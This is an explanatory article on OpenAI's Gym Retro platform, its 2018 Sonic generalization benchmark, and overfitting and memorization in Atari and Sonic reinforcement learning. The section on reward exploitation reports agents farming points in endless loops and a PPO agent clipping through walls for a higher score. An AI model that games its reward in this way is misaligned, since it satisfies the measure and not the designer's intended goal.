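# Gym Retro, OpenAI's 2018 Sonic contest, and overfitting to training environments in reinforcement learning

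## Why were game-playing agents tested on the games they had trained on?

Gym Retro is a software platform that turns classic console games into environments for training AI agents. The AI company OpenAI released it in the spring of 2018 and ran an accompanying two-month contest on *Sonic the Hedgehog*, a series of side-scrolling games for the Sega Genesis console. Contestants could train their agents on one set of levels, but OpenAI scored the agents on other levels that it had built for the test and withheld from contestants. The best entry earned less than half of the available points. Testing agents on levels they hadn't trained on was unusual at the time. Most researchers who trained an agent on a video game reported how well it played that same game, because of how these agents learn and what their designers wanted to show.

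The agents learn by reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program improves by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. In Space Invaders on the Atari 2600, for example, the player slides a cannon along the bottom of the screen and shoots at descending rows of aliens. The *agent* is the program that controls the cannon, and the *environment* is the game, together with its rules for reward and for ending an attempt. At each *timestep* the agent receives an *observation*, the pixels on the screen, and chooses an *action*, such as moving left or firing. The environment then returns a *reward*, here the change in score, and the next screen. An *episode* is one attempt, from the opening formation to the loss of the last cannon. The agent's *policy* is its rule for turning observations into actions, and learning means changing the policy so that episodes bring in more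 reward. This is difficult because reward comes late. A shot takes time to reach an alien, and *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) points out that in some games thousands of timesteps can separate an action from its reward.

### DQN, Rainbow and PPO

Mnih and colleagues handled delayed rewards by training a neural network called a deep Q-network, or DQN. Its input is the last four frames, because a single frame would not show which way a missile is moving. For each possible action, it outputs an *action value*, which estimates the total future reward if the agent takes that action now and plays well afterwards, with distant rewards counting for a little less than near ones. The agent usually picks the action with the highest value but occasionally picks at random, which gives it a chance to find something better. It stores its recent experience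 in a large memory and trains on random samples from it. For each sample, the algorithm compares the network's estimate with a slightly better-informed target, which is the reward that followed plus the discounted value of the best action on the next screen. Suppose the network's estimate for firing is 5.0, the shot earned a reward of 1, and the best next action has a value of 6.0. With a discount of 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 6.0 = 6.94, so training raises the estimate slightly. Over millions of such corrections, the value of a reward spreads back to the actions that led to it.

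*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined DQN with six improvements that had already been published separately. DQN tends to overestimate the value of actions, because picking the highest of several noisy estimates favors the ones that are too high, so Rainbow uses one network to pick the next action and another to value it. It samples memories more often when it has more left to learn from them. It adds up the rewards of three timesteps before relying on an estimate. It predicts a whole distribution of possible total rewards instead of an average, estimates separately how good a situation is and how much each action adds, and explores using random noise inside the network. When Hessel and colleagues removed the components one at a time, performance fell most without the selective sampling or the three-step rewards. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human expert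 100%, Rainbow's median score over 57 Atari games was 223%, against 79% for DQN.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. Its network outputs a probability for each action. After the agent has played for a while, the algorithm checks whether each action it took led to a better or worse result than the network had predicted for that situation. It then makes the actions that beat the prediction more probable and the others less probable. Because a batch of play is a small sample, training on it repeatedly can change a working policy too much and ruin it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) therefore removes the incentive for large changes. At the paper's best setting, if an action that beat the prediction had a probability of 0.10 when the batch began, the algorithm has no incentive to raise it above 0.12. After a few passes,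 the algorithm discards the batch and collects a new one with the updated policy, whereas DQN and Rainbow keep learning from old experience. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it, though the second average was negative only because of a very low score on one task.

### A new network for every game

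In supervised learning, where a program learns from labeled examples, researchers guard against memorization by testing the program on examples it wasn't trained on. To build a program that tells cats from dogs, for instance, they might collect 10,000 labeled photographs, train on 8,000 of them and use the other 2,000 only for testing. A program that had merely stored the 8,000 photographs with their labels would score perfectly on those but do no better than guessing on the other 2,000.

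Atari research adopted half of this rule. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues built its standard platform, the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), to give programs a common interface to Atari 2600 games. In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), they used five games to tune their algorithms' settings and another 50 to test the algorithms. This split kept the researchers from tuning on the test games, but it did not keep agents from training on them. For each of the 50 test games, a new agent started from nothing, practiced that game, and was scored on it.

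DQN followed the same pattern. Mnih and colleagues began with seven games in 2013, and by 2015 the algorithm had reached roughly the level of a professional human tester across 49 games. Google's *From Pixels to Actions* (2015), a post announcing the result, stressed that DQN worked "out of the box", with the same network design and tuning parameters for every game. However, each game had its own trained network. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network that had learned one game could not play another well.

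Testing agents on the games they had trained on made sense because researchers wanted to know whether a single learning procedure could handle dozens of dissimilar games without the hand-designed visual features that earlier programs had relied on. They were evaluating the procedure, which was tested on games its designers had not tuned it for, and each trained agent was only evidence that the procedure had worked once more. Testing a Pong network on Space Invaders would not have been very informative either. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) observed that the ALE games differ so much that large gains from transferring between them may not be possible.

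Another reason was that reinforcement learning researchers traditionally expect an agent to keep improving while it acts, so there is no natural point at which training stops and testing begins. Schulman and colleagues compared algorithms on Atari by the average reward during training, over the whole run and over its last 100 episodes. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017), a review of how researchers were using the platform, recommended a measure of that kind as the standard. It also criticized how some later researchers had treated the split between games. Some had tuned their settings on the entire suite, and some had tuned them separately for each game. Both practices include tuning on the test games, which breaks even the half of the rule that Bellemare and colleagues had kept.

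### Playing from memory

A score on a familiar game is good evidence of skill only if the agent cannot get it by rote. On the Atari it could, which is why OpenAI complained in *Retro Contest* (2018) that testing agents on their training games favors memorization. The console had no source of randomness. *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) explains how game programmers got around this. They wrote a fixed starting number into the cartridge, and the game used it to generate a new pseudo-random number on every frame, including on the title screen. People press start at slightly different times, so each game began at a different point in the sequence and played out differently, but a program can press start on the same frame every time. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) even contained code to guarantee an identical starting state, and the same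 sequence of buttons then always produced the same game.

Several of the ALE's creators developed an algorithm called the Brute, which exploits this determinism. It records everything it has tried as a tree that begins at the start of the game and branches with each choice of button until the episode ends. After each episode, the algorithm goes back along the path it just played and updates each fork with the best total score that any continuation has produced so far. In the next episode it follows the best path on record, with a rare random deviation to look for something better. If the deviation leads to a higher score, it becomes part of the path. Because the game never varies, trying a sequence once permanently establishes its value, and the Brute never needs to recognize an alien or a missile.

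Machado and colleagues report that the Brute beat the best learning method of the day on 45 of 55 games in an earlier comparison that used a different test procedure. In their own trials on five games, it outscored DQN on two. On Space Invaders, it averaged 1,432 points to DQN's 673.

Their remedy was *sticky actions*. On every frame, the environment has a 25% chance of ignoring the agent's new choice and repeating the last action it carried out. Hausknecht and Stone had already tried a version of this on 61 games. Of the three ways of adding randomness they compared, it most reduced the performance of an agent they knew to be memorizing and least reduced that of an agent trained with some randomness. The table gives average scores from Machado and colleagues after 50 million frames.

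| Game | The Brute, no randomness | The Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute collapses under sticky actions because a long recorded sequence rarely plays back exactly. Each switch from one button to another happens on time with probability 0.75, so a sequence with 20 switches runs exactly as recorded with probability 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. After the first late switch, the cannon is slightly to one side of where it was in the recording, and the remaining button presses no longer fit the situation. DQN chooses from the current screen, so it can correct for a late press at the next opportunity. Even so, *Dopamine* (2018), which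 describes a software framework for such experiments, reports that sticky actions typically lower the scores of both DQN and Rainbow somewhat, though Rainbow stays ahead. The method became popular, and OpenAI's Sonic benchmark uses a variant of it.

But sticky actions change only the timing of the agent's own moves. The aliens' starting formation, the positions of the shields, the rules and the artwork are the same in every episode. An agent that responds to what is on the screen can pass this test and still depend on details of the one game it has practiced.

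Hessel and colleagues tested Rainbow for overfitting by changing where its episodes began. The 223% median came from episodes that opened in the usual way, apart from a short random pause. When they started the agent from positions in the early part of human experts' games, which it might never have reached by itself, the median was 153%. They took the size of the drop as a sign of how far an agent had overfitted to its own usual paths through a game. That interpretation is plausible but probably somewhat too strong, because scores from different starting points are hard to compare. Machado and colleagues give the example of Pong, where an agent that joins late can no longer collect all 21 points. Still, Rainbow chose its actions from the pixels, with no stored script, and changing the starting position within the same game lowered its median score by almost a third.

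### Overfitting and the generalization gap

*Overfitting* means learning features of the training environments that do not help in new ones. To measure it, researchers need new environments that resemble the old ones, such as further levels of the same game. In a hypothetical example, an agent trains on ten levels of a platform game until it averages 6,000 points. Researchers then run a *zero-shot test*, in which the agent plays five new levels without any further learning, and it averages 2,500. The *generalization gap* is the average score on the training levels minus the average score on the new ones, in this case 6,000 − 2,500 = 3,500 points. The agent may have learned where a particular pit lies or when to jump for a particular platform, which raised its score on the training levels but did not help on the new ones.

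If the five new levels happen to be harder, part of the 3,500-point gap reflects their difficulty rather than overfitting. A small gap also doesn't show that an agent plays well, since an agent that averages 900 points on both the training levels and the new ones has a gap of zero.

The researchers might instead let the agent practice on the new levels. Continuing to train a trained network like this is called *fine-tuning*. Say the agent reaches 4,000 points after a fixed amount of practice, while a network that starts from scratch reaches 3,200 with the same amount. The 800-point difference is *transfer*, an improvement on new levels that comes from experience of other levels. Transfer can also be negative, when what the agent learned earlier hurts its performance on the new levels. This agent shows both a wide generalization gap and useful transfer, because it plays new levels far worse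 than old ones but learns them faster than an untrained network.

The usual Atari score corresponds only to the 6,000 in this example. Researchers who trained and tested on a single game had no second average to subtract from it, so a policy that relied on details specific to that game could earn the same score as one that could also handle a new level.

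## How did Gym Retro turn console games into learning environments?

To test how an agent copes with new levels, researchers need many games that a program can play. OpenAI first tried to provide these games through Universe, a platform it released in December 2016. Universe was to cover more than a thousand games as well as desktop programs such as web browsers, according to MIT Technology Review's *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything on a Computer* (2016). It could include almost any program because it didn't need access to the program's code. OpenAI put each program in a Docker container, a sealed package that runs the same way on different computers, and connected the agent to it through VNC, a system for controlling a computer remotely. The agent received the pixels on the screen and sent back keystrokes and mouse movements, much as a person would.

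OpenAI could not get good results from this design. When it announced Gym Retro, it said the problem was that Universe's environments ran asynchronously, could only run in real time, and were often unreliable because the software had to detect the game's state from the screen.

Running asynchronously meant that the game did not pause for the agent. In Dusk Drive, a browser racing game that OpenAI gave as an example, the car kept moving while the agent's network was choosing an action or learning from the last one. By the time a keystroke arrived, the screen it was meant for had changed, so the same agent could do worse on a slower computer. Real time was also a problem because these algorithms need so much practice. At 60 frames per second, one copy of a game would need more than nine days to produce the 50 million frames behind the Atari scores in the previous section.

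Only a few hundred of the original environments had any reward signal, and that signal could also be wrong. Packt's *OpenAI Universe*, a textbook chapter, describes a small "rewarder" program that ran in the container beside the game and sent the agent its reward. Such software had no access to the game's internals, so it had to work from the picture. If it misread a digit of the score, the agent was rewarded for something it had not done.

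Gym Retro avoids these problems by running an emulator, a program that imitates a console's hardware. The agent's code sends button presses to the emulator, which advances the game by one frame, about 1/60 of a second, and returns the new picture and the reward. The emulator then stops until the next call, so the agent can take as long as it likes over a decision without missing anything. The emulator can also run faster than the original console. stable-retro-turbo's *Fast Python 3.14 wheels for stable-retro RL workloads*, which describes a modern offshoot of Gym Retro, reports that eight copies of Super Mario Bros. together ran at about 4,076 steps per second before the developer's optimizations. Even if each step was only a single frame, every copy was running at more than eight times normal speed. Because the emulator holds the console's memory, Gym Retro can look up the score there instead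 of recognizing it on the screen.

The drawback was a much narrower range of programs. Gym Retro can run only games for consoles that have a suitable emulator, so it cannot run a web browser or a modern PC game.

### From cartridge to reward

Console games don't provide a learning algorithm with a starting point for each episode, a measure of success or a condition for stopping. Gym Retro adds these in a set of files called an *integration*.

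An integration begins with the *ROM*, a file containing the original game's code and data, which the emulator loads as a console would load a cartridge. The next part is a *save state*, a snapshot of the whole console at one moment, usually the first moment of a level at which the player can move. Gym Retro restores this snapshot at the start of every episode, so the agent never has to navigate the menus. An integration can have a save state for the beginning of each level, so researchers can easily split a game into training levels and held-out test levels by dividing up the save states.

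The *data* file lists where useful numbers from the game are stored in the console's memory and in what format. The *scenario* file uses those numbers to define the reward and when an episode ends. Gym Retro's guide to adding games, *Game Integration*, illustrates both files with Airstriker, a non-commercial shooting game for the Sega Genesis.

| Variable | Memory address | Format | Use in the scenario |
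|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 16712270 | Four bytes, unsigned | Reward is the change in score × 1.0 |
| Lives | 16712282 | Two bytes, unsigned | Must be 0 for the episode to end |
| Game over | 16712294 | Two bytes, unsigned | Must be 1 for the episode to end |

Airstriker stores its score in four bytes starting at address 16712270. Each byte holds a number from 0 to 255, and the most significant byte comes first, so each byte counts for 256 times as much as the one after it. If the bytes are 0, 0, 1 and 44, the score is 1 × 256 + 44 = 300. Suppose the agent then shoots an enemy, and on the next step the bytes are 0, 0, 1 and 94, so the score is 350. Gym Retro subtracts the old score from the new one and multiplies the difference by the coefficient in the scenario file, so the reward is (350 − 300) × 1.0 = 50. If the agent hits nothing on the following step, the score stays at 350 and the reward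 is 0.

Scenario files can also apply a different coefficient when a variable falls, which would let a designer penalize lost health, and can add a fixed reward or penalty on every step. They can end an episode when any one of several conditions holds or, as in Airstriker, only when all of them do.

Gym Retro runs games on existing emulators, such as Stella for the Atari 2600 and Genesis Plus GX for Sega's machines. It communicates with them through *libretro*, a common programming interface, so Nichol and colleagues could add a new console without redesigning the rest of the platform. Gym Retro presents every game to the agent through Gym, OpenAI's standard Python interface for reinforcement learning environments. The observation is a color image, and the action is a list of ones and zeros that shows which buttons are pressed, with 12 entries for a Genesis game. A researcher can therefore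 switch from one Genesis game to another without rewriting the learning algorithm.

Gym Retro was inspired by the Retro Learning Environment, an earlier platform that also used the libretro interface but defined its environments in C++ code. OpenAI replaced that code with short text files in the standard JSON format, which made new games easier to add.

### Finding the score in memory

The hard part of an integration is finding the right addresses, because nothing in the console's memory is labeled. OpenAI built a graphical tool for this and published it with the full version of the platform, announced in *Gym Retro* (2018). The user loads a ROM, plays through the menus to the start of a level, and saves the state, then searches the memory for a value that changes with the score on the screen. To confirm a candidate, the user overwrites it and checks whether the game responds. If nothing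 happens, the address probably holds a copy, such as the high score, which often equals the current score.

Even with the right memory address, a value can be misread if its format is wrong. The same byte can mean 129, −127 or 81, depending on which of three common formats the game's programmers chose. Some games drop the final zeros and store a displayed score of 2,400 as 24. Reading too many bytes is more dangerous, because the score may look correct until a later level, where the game uses the neighboring memory for something else and the score appears to be enormous. An agent that reached that level would receive a huge unearned reward and would learn to repeat whatever it had just done.

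The end of an episode can be just as hard to define. A variable that seems to mark the game-over screen may also switch on briefly between levels, which would end the episode just as the agent finished a level. Gym Retro's guide therefore recommends a simple, reliable rule that is slightly wrong, such as stopping with one life left, over a more accurate one that sometimes fails.

Integrators can check for such errors with replays, which the tool saves as "movie" files. These files are small because they contain only a starting state and the sequence of button presses, from which the emulator can recreate every picture. Researchers can also use them to watch what an agent did or to store human play as training data. OpenAI released recordings of people completing the Sonic levels, partly so that an agent could begin practice at random points in a level and see areas it might never have reached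 from the start.

Replays work because the emulated games are deterministic, which again lets an agent play from memory. Gym Retro's *Getting Started* includes a runnable example of the Brute, the algorithm that replays recorded button sequences without looking at the screen. The platform provides levels for testing generalization, but researchers still have to add randomness and separate the training levels from the test levels, as the Sonic benchmark did.

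OpenAI released Gym Retro without most of the games. According to Gym Retro's documentation, it included ten non-commercial ROMs for testing, among them Airstriker and several graphics demos. Users had to obtain the rest themselves, presumably because the commercial games were still under copyright. For the first batch of Genesis games, they could buy a collection that Sega sold through the online store Steam.

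An import script then searched the user's folder for files it recognized. It calculated each file's hash, a short fingerprint of the contents, and compared it with the one stored in each integration. The hash identifies the version of a game as well as its title. Publishers often released different versions in different regions, and another version might keep its score at a different memory address, so an integration is reliable only with the exact ROM it was built for.

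### Two releases in two months

OpenAI released a beta version of Gym Retro on April 5, 2018, the day the Sonic contest opened. The beta contained 30 Genesis games and 62 of the Atari games from the Arcade Learning Environment.

The Genesis games were the more important addition for research on transfer. The Atari games have little in common, but a typical Genesis game has many levels with the same physics and the same-looking objects, arranged in different layouts. An agent that has learned how high its character jumps, or which objects are dangerous, could in principle use that knowledge on the next level, where a memorized route would be useless. The games are also more complex. OpenAI says the Genesis has more than 500 times as much memory as the Atari, better graphics and a greater range of control inputs.

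The full version followed on May 25 and raised the total to over 1,000 games. It added the Sega Master System and Nintendo's NES, SNES and Game Boy, with preliminary support for four more machines. Some of the new integrations were still experimental, and OpenAI asked users to report bugs. OpenAI kept the new code on a separate branch until the contest ended so that the update would not break contestants' programs.

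With so many games, OpenAI hoped to study transfer between different games as well as between levels of one game. But the algorithms available in 2018 could not learn every game, even when trained on one at a time. PPO did very well on games like Gradius, a space shooter in which players earn points for each enemy they shoot and survive mostly through quick reactions. Many of the other games reward the player only rarely or require planning more than a few seconds ahead, and OpenAI expected that the full collection would require new techniques.

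### When agents exploited the reward

Reading the score from memory gives the agent the number the game recorded, but a higher number doesn't necessarily mean better play. Ideally, an agent would receive one point for finishing the game and nothing for anything else. But according to Gym Retro's guide, existing algorithms make no progress with such a distant reward. Integrators therefore use a more frequent reward, usually the score, and hope that an agent that maximizes it will also finish the game.

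OpenAI showed agents playing Cheese Cat-Astrophe and Blades of Vengeance whose characters became trapped in an endless loop because going round it earned points quickly. OpenAI called this reward farming and said that it had found numerous examples while developing the platform. According to the guide, it can happen in some games because a player can stand in one place and attack the same enemy every time it reappears. The guide recommends replacing the score with another measure of progress, although a suitable one is often specific to the game.

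Sonic's reward is a measure of this kind, based on how far right the character has moved in the level, so an agent gains nothing by going round in circles. But OpenAI found that an agent trained with PPO learned to exploit a flaw in the game by slipping through the walls of a level and continuing to the right. This was real progress through the level, and it earned the agent a higher score than playing properly.

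Neither behavior is necessarily overfitting. If enemies reappear in every level, or if walls everywhere have the same flaw, the trick will also work on held-out levels, and the agent's score will look like evidence of general skill. Testing on new levels can reveal whether an agent has memorized its training levels, but not whether the reward measures what the designer wanted.

### From OpenAI to stable-retro

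OpenAI released the last version of Gym Retro, *gym-retro 0.8.0*, on May 1, 2020, about two years after the contest. It put the project into maintenance, promising only bug fixes and minor updates. The last version supports Python 3.6 to 3.8, but Python's developers no longer support any of those versions. OpenAI archived the repository on May 29, 2026, making it read-only, though people can still copy the code.

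By then, development had moved to stable-retro, a version that Mathieu Poliquin and other contributors maintain under the Farama Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after open-source reinforcement learning software. It uses Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Gym, and keeps the same kinds of integration files, so the work on the original thousand games was not lost. Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2025) list the Sega 32X, Sega CD and Sega Saturn among the additions in version 0.9.1 of August 2023. Version 0.9.9 also supports the Nintendo 64, the Nintendo DS, arcade machines and, on Linux only, the Sega Dreamcast. For the Saturn and Dreamcast, users must supply the console's built-in startup software as well as the games.

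The fork had apparently reached version 1.0.0 by June 13, 2026. On that day, the Python package index PyPI (2026) listed version 1.0.0.post1 of stable-retro-turbo, which takes the first part of its version number from the stable-retro release it is based on. The current instructions, in Farama Foundation's *Getting Started*, cover Python 3.10 to 3.14 and use the package name `stable_retro` instead of `retro`. Programs that use the old name still run, but with a warning.

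## What did the Sonic benchmark measure?

Gym Retro included many levels but no standard way to compare agents on them. In April 2018, Nichol and colleagues proposed one for Sonic the Hedgehog. They wanted to end the habit of testing agents on their training environments, and they modeled the benchmark partly on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Researchers use Omniglot to test whether a program that has learned many characters can learn a new one from a few examples. Similarly, an agent that has played many Sonic levels should need less practice to learn another.

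The benchmark therefore measures how well an agent plays, on average, while learning an unfamiliar level with a fixed amount of practice, not how well it plays that level on its first attempt.

### Familiar scenery, new layouts

The levels come from *Sonic the Hedgehog*, *Sonic the Hedgehog 2* and *Sonic 3 & Knuckles*, which have very similar rules and controls. Each game consists of zones, and most zones have two or three acts. Each act counts as one *level*. Acts in the same zone usually share textures and objects but differ in layout. Nichol and colleagues used 58 levels, 47 for training and 11 for testing.

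OpenAI chose the test levels by randomly picking zones with more than one act, then randomly picking one act from each. The training set therefore contains at least one other act from the zone of every test level.

| Game | Test level | Training levels from the same zone |
|---|---|---|
| Sonic the Hedgehog | Green Hill, Act 2 | Acts 1 and 3 |
| Sonic the Hedgehog | Spring Yard, Act 1 | Acts 2 and 3 |
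| Sonic the Hedgehog | Star Light, Act 3 | Acts 1 and 2 |
| Sonic the Hedgehog | Scrap Brain, Act 1 | Act 2 |
| Sonic the Hedgehog 2 | Metropolis, Act 3 | Acts 1 and 2 |
| Sonic the Hedgehog 2 | Hill Top, Act 2 | Act 1 |
| Sonic the Hedgehog 2 | Casino Night, Act 2 | Act 1 |
| Sonic 3 & Knuckles | Angel Island, Act 2 | Act 1 |
| Sonic 3 & Knuckles | Hydrocity, Act 1 | Act 2 |
| Sonic 3 & Knuckles | Flying Battery, Act 2 | Act 1 |
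| Sonic 3 & Knuckles | Lava Reef, Act 1 | Act 2 |

The test levels mostly differ from the training levels in how they arrange familiar elements. Hydrocity Act 1, for example, has a door that opens when the player jumps on a button. An agent that had learned from other levels what such buttons do would have an advantage.

Every test level belongs to a zone that also appears in training, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well an agent copes with entirely unfamiliar scenery or with a game that has different rules. Nichol and colleagues could have tested unfamiliar scenery by keeping a whole zone out of training. They wanted to focus on exploration, navigation and speed, so they also left out the boss fights at the end of many levels, which are unlike the rest of the game. In those levels, the finish line is just before the fight.

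A few other acts did not fit the reward, which depends on how far right the agent gets. One was apparently Scrap Brain Act 3. The Chinese blog post *openAI的比赛retro contest的一些细节设置(Detail)* includes a copy of the contest's reward script, which gives a finishing position for every other act of the first game but marks this one as having none.

The split also depends on researchers' honesty, since anyone who owns the games can train on the 11 test acts. OpenAI presumably built new levels for its contest to prevent this.

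### Screens, buttons and late presses

At each timestep the agent receives a color image 320 pixels wide and 224 pixels tall. It gets no separate information about Sonic's position or speed. It responds by choosing which of 12 buttons to press, which allows 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. Only eight of them are essential in Sonic:

- no button
- left
- right
- down
- B, which makes Sonic jump
- left and down
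- right and down
- down and B, which in the later games charges up a burst of speed

Up is also occasionally useful. An agent that starts by pressing buttons at random would waste most of its time on the other combinations, so OpenAI restricted its own learning agents to a short list. This makes learning much easier, but it relies on people, rather than the agent's experience, to identify which buttons matter.

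The agent makes one decision every four frames, so a timestep lasts about 1/15 of a second. The benchmark uses *sticky frame skip* to discourage agents from replaying a script. Each action has a 25% chance of starting one frame late, in which case the previous action continues during that frame. If the agent switches from running to jumping, for example, Sonic sometimes takes off 1/60 of a second late and a few pixels further on.

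This delay is milder than the sticky actions used on Atari games, which could hold up a button press for several frames in a row. In Sonic the delay never exceeds one frame, and a recorded button sequence can often still work despite it. OpenAI's scripted program JERK (Just Enough Retained Knowledge) replays its best button sequences without using any input from the screen, and still outscored PPO trained from scratch.

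An episode ends when the agent reaches the finish line, loses a life or has played for 4,500 timesteps, about five minutes. Agents may not restart early, so one that gets stuck usually stays stuck until time runs out.

### Points for moving right

The agent earns up to 9,000 points for distance and up to 1,000 for speed. If *d* is the fraction of the horizontal distance between the start and the finish line that it has covered when the episode ends, its total is

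9,000 × *d*

unless it finishes the level. If it finishes at timestep *t*, the total is

9,000 + 1,000 × (1 − *t*/4,500).

An agent that dies 60% of the way through gets 9,000 × 0.6 = 5,400 points. One that finishes at timestep 1,500 gets 9,000 + 1,000 × (1 − 1,500/4,500), or about 9,667. No agent can finish instantly, so the highest achievable score is between 9,000 and 10,000.

Rewarding the fraction of the distance covered makes levels of different lengths comparable. The contest's script puts the finish line of Spring Yard Act 3 at horizontal position 11,139 and that of Labyrinth Act 2 at 4,432. If agents earned a point per pixel, the longer level would count more than twice as much in an average. With the formula, covering 1% of either level earns 90 points.

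The time bonus has much less influence. An agent that finishes at timestep 3,000 instead of 1,500 loses only 333 points. Nichol and colleagues also note that a learning agent, because it discounts distant rewards, may be unable to use a bonus at the end of an episode. Their PPO agent used a discount of 0.99 per timestep, so a bonus 1,000 timesteps away counted for 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, of its value. The same discount still gave the agent a reason to hurry, because distance points counted for more when it collected them sooner.

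The agent earns the distance points as it moves right and loses them if it moves left. This frequent feedback lets algorithms like PPO and DQN make progress quickly on a new level, but it can also mislead them. Nichol and colleagues illustrate the problem with Labyrinth Zone Act 2, a training level where the route leads right, doubles back to the left, and then leads right again. If the first stretch takes the agent 20% of the way, for 1,800 points, and the route then returns to the 10% mark, the agent loses 900 points by going back. Its total does not exceed 1,800 until it passes the 20% mark again.

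An average human player needs 20 to 30 seconds, or 300 to 450 timesteps, to complete the real detour. An agent that tries a few steps to the left loses reward and gets no signal that the loss is temporary. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 300 timesteps away counts for only about 5% of its value. Staying put would earn more in the short run, so even an agent that had once completed the detour would have little incentive to repeat it.

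The paper's own agents learned from a different reward, which gave them points only when they got further right than they had been before in that episode. In the example, an agent would still get 1,800 points for the first stretch, but it would lose nothing on the way back and earn nothing until it passed the 20% mark again. This change improved performance considerably, but it only removed the penalty for turning back. The agent still had to discover by chance when to turn back and for how long. A PPO agent trained on all 47 training levels, including this one, averaged just 1,338 points on it at the end of training.

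### A million timesteps on each test level

Researchers may train an agent on the 47 training levels for as long as they like. The agent then plays each test level for one million timesteps, about 18.5 hours of game time, and can keep learning as it plays. It starts each test level with only what it learned in training. Its score for a level is the average total reward over all its episodes, including the first ones. The final score is the average over the 11 test levels.

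Suppose an agent plays 500 episodes of 1,000 timesteps each and scores 2,000 points in every one. It then improves and plays 250 episodes of 2,000 timesteps each, scoring 5,000. It has used its million timesteps, and its score is

(500 × 2,000 + 250 × 5,000) / 750 = 3,000.

By the end the agent earns 5,000 points per episode, but its benchmark score is much lower because the early episodes count too. In OpenAI's own tests on Spring Yard Act 1, Rainbow without earlier practice averaged 1,788 points, although it had reached 3,861 by the end.

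Averaging over episodes also gives early play more weight than its share of the time. In the example, both halves last 500,000 timesteps, but the first contains twice as many episodes. An average over time would be 3,500. Agents that improve often survive longer, so averaging over episodes tends to give extra weight to the period when they were dying quickly.

An agent that scored 3,000 in every episode and never improved would get the same result as the agent in the example. A score can therefore reflect a good start, fast learning or both. On the Atari, Machado and colleagues had preferred to average only the most recent episodes, partly because an average over a whole run cannot distinguish steady progress from unstable learning. But measuring only the end of the Sonic test would have missed the main benefit Nichol and colleagues were looking for, that an experienced agent might learn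 a new level sooner.

### Is this still training on the test level?

Nichol and colleagues wanted a test that was easier than a zero-shot test but harder than one with unlimited practice. An agent with unlimited practice may be able to learn each level from scratch, without experience of other levels. They settled on a limit of a million timesteps because existing algorithms could make some progress in that time.

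A million timesteps is still a lot of practice. It allows 222 episodes even if every one runs to the five-minute limit, and agents that die early play many more. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey of algorithms that learn how to learn, uses "few-shot" for adaptation within a few episodes and "many-shot" for problems that may take thousands or more. The Sonic benchmark falls between the two, although Nichol and colleagues presented it as a test of few-shot learning.

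One objection is that an agent which learns on a test level is still training where it is tested, the practice the Sonic paper had criticized. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, exclude any further training on the test environments, and their list of 55 environments for studying generalization does not include the Sonic benchmark. They argue that reinforcement learning is often too slow or unsafe for the real world, where a robot cannot crash hundreds of times while it learns a new building. Even a system that continues to learn has to be reasonably good from the start. And if engineers have to verify a system before it is used, they may have to repeat the expensive verification every time it changes.

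*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018), to which three of the benchmark's authors contributed, names the Sonic benchmark as its most direct inspiration but tests agents on new levels without first fine-tuning them on those levels. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes using the Sonic split in the same way, by training an agent on the 47 levels and then measuring its reward on the other 11.

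A single high score doesn't show that an agent has learned skills it could use on other levels. An agent with no experience of other levels may score well just by using its million timesteps to learn one route through the test level. Researchers can still use the benchmark to test for transfer by running the same algorithm with and without practice on the training levels and comparing the two test scores.

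This comparison can also detect transfer that a zero-shot test would miss. *Kinetix* (2024) trained a general agent on a large number of randomly generated physics tasks and tested it on unseen ones. The agent failed zero-shot on two difficult tasks with simulated walking and hopping robots, but it could complete both after fine-tuning. Agents trained from scratch with the same amount of practice could not do so consistently. On one task that involved steering around large obstacles, however, the fine-tuned agent learned more slowly than the one trained from scratch.

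The two kinds of test therefore measure different things, and which one is better depends on whether the agent will have a chance to practice. Researchers remain interested in how efficiently agents learn. For example, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines general intelligence partly by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and its benchmark places agents in unfamiliar interactive environments without telling them the goal.

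### The authors' own doubts

Nichol and colleagues listed four possible weaknesses of the benchmark and said that only further work could confirm them or rule them out. One was that an agent might solve a Sonic level in far fewer than the million timesteps allowed, even without any transfer. The limit would then be too generous to show whether earlier practice mattered. The contest gave some evidence against this, because even the winning agent earned less than half of the points on levels of similar design.

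They also worried that tricks specific to Sonic might do better than general learning methods. After the contest, OpenAI wrote that the winning entries were general methods and that this suggested "one can't cheat through this problem". That conclusion is too strong. The result is encouraging, but it shows only that no contestant found a winning trick in two months.

A related concern was that exploration methods that work in Sonic might not work in other games. JERK, for example, runs right, jumps at random, and goes left for a while when it stops earning points. This is a sensible way to explore a Sonic level, but it would be of little use in a game where the goal could lie in any direction.

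The remaining doubt was that mastering a Sonic level requires some memorization, and an algorithm that can memorize a level quickly may not be good at other tasks. Sticky frame skip does not remove the advantage of memorizing, because the layout is the same in every episode and what the agent remembers of it stays useful for the whole million timesteps.

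## How much did practice on other levels help OpenAI's own agents?

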